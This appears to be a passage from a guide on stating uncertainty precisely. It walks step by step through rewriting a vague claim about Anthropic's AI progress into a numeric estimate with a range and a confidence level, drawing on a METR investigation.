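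Professionals who dislike numbers may get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts added figures to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they accepted them over time. The head of the trial reported that people paid more attention to the judgments.

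### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "AI progress at Anthropic has sped up substantially" can show how this works in practice. METR's November 2026 investigation supplies the figures.

1. Name the measure. "AI progress" could mean revenue, lines of code or scientific discoveries. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks.
2. Add the baseline. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025.
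3. Add the period. The faster pace began around October 2025, and METR finished its work at the end of October 2026.
4. Replace the adjective with an estimate and a range. METR's best estimate was about 2x, and most of its team would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The narrower interval of 1.5x to 2.8x would be a mistake here, because it covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores.
5. Say how probable the range is. METR didn't give a probability for 1.3x to 3x. This example assumes 80%, which only METR's team could confirm.
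6. Give the confidence and the reason for it. The team had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence, and the ratio on Anthropic's index changes a lot under other reasonable assumptions. "Medium" seems right.

The result is:

> From October 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 1.3 and 3 times. Confidence is medium because much of the evidence is unpublished and the estimate depends on how the index measures difficulty.

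This is about eight times as long as the original, so it belongs in the body of a report. A headline or summary could keep the most important parts: "Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in 2024–25 on well-specified tasks (probably 1.3x to 3x)". Neither version contains "substantially", but readers can judge from the numbers whether the speed-up is substantial. It very probably is for someone who counts anything above 1.25x, but it might not be for someone who requires a doubling.
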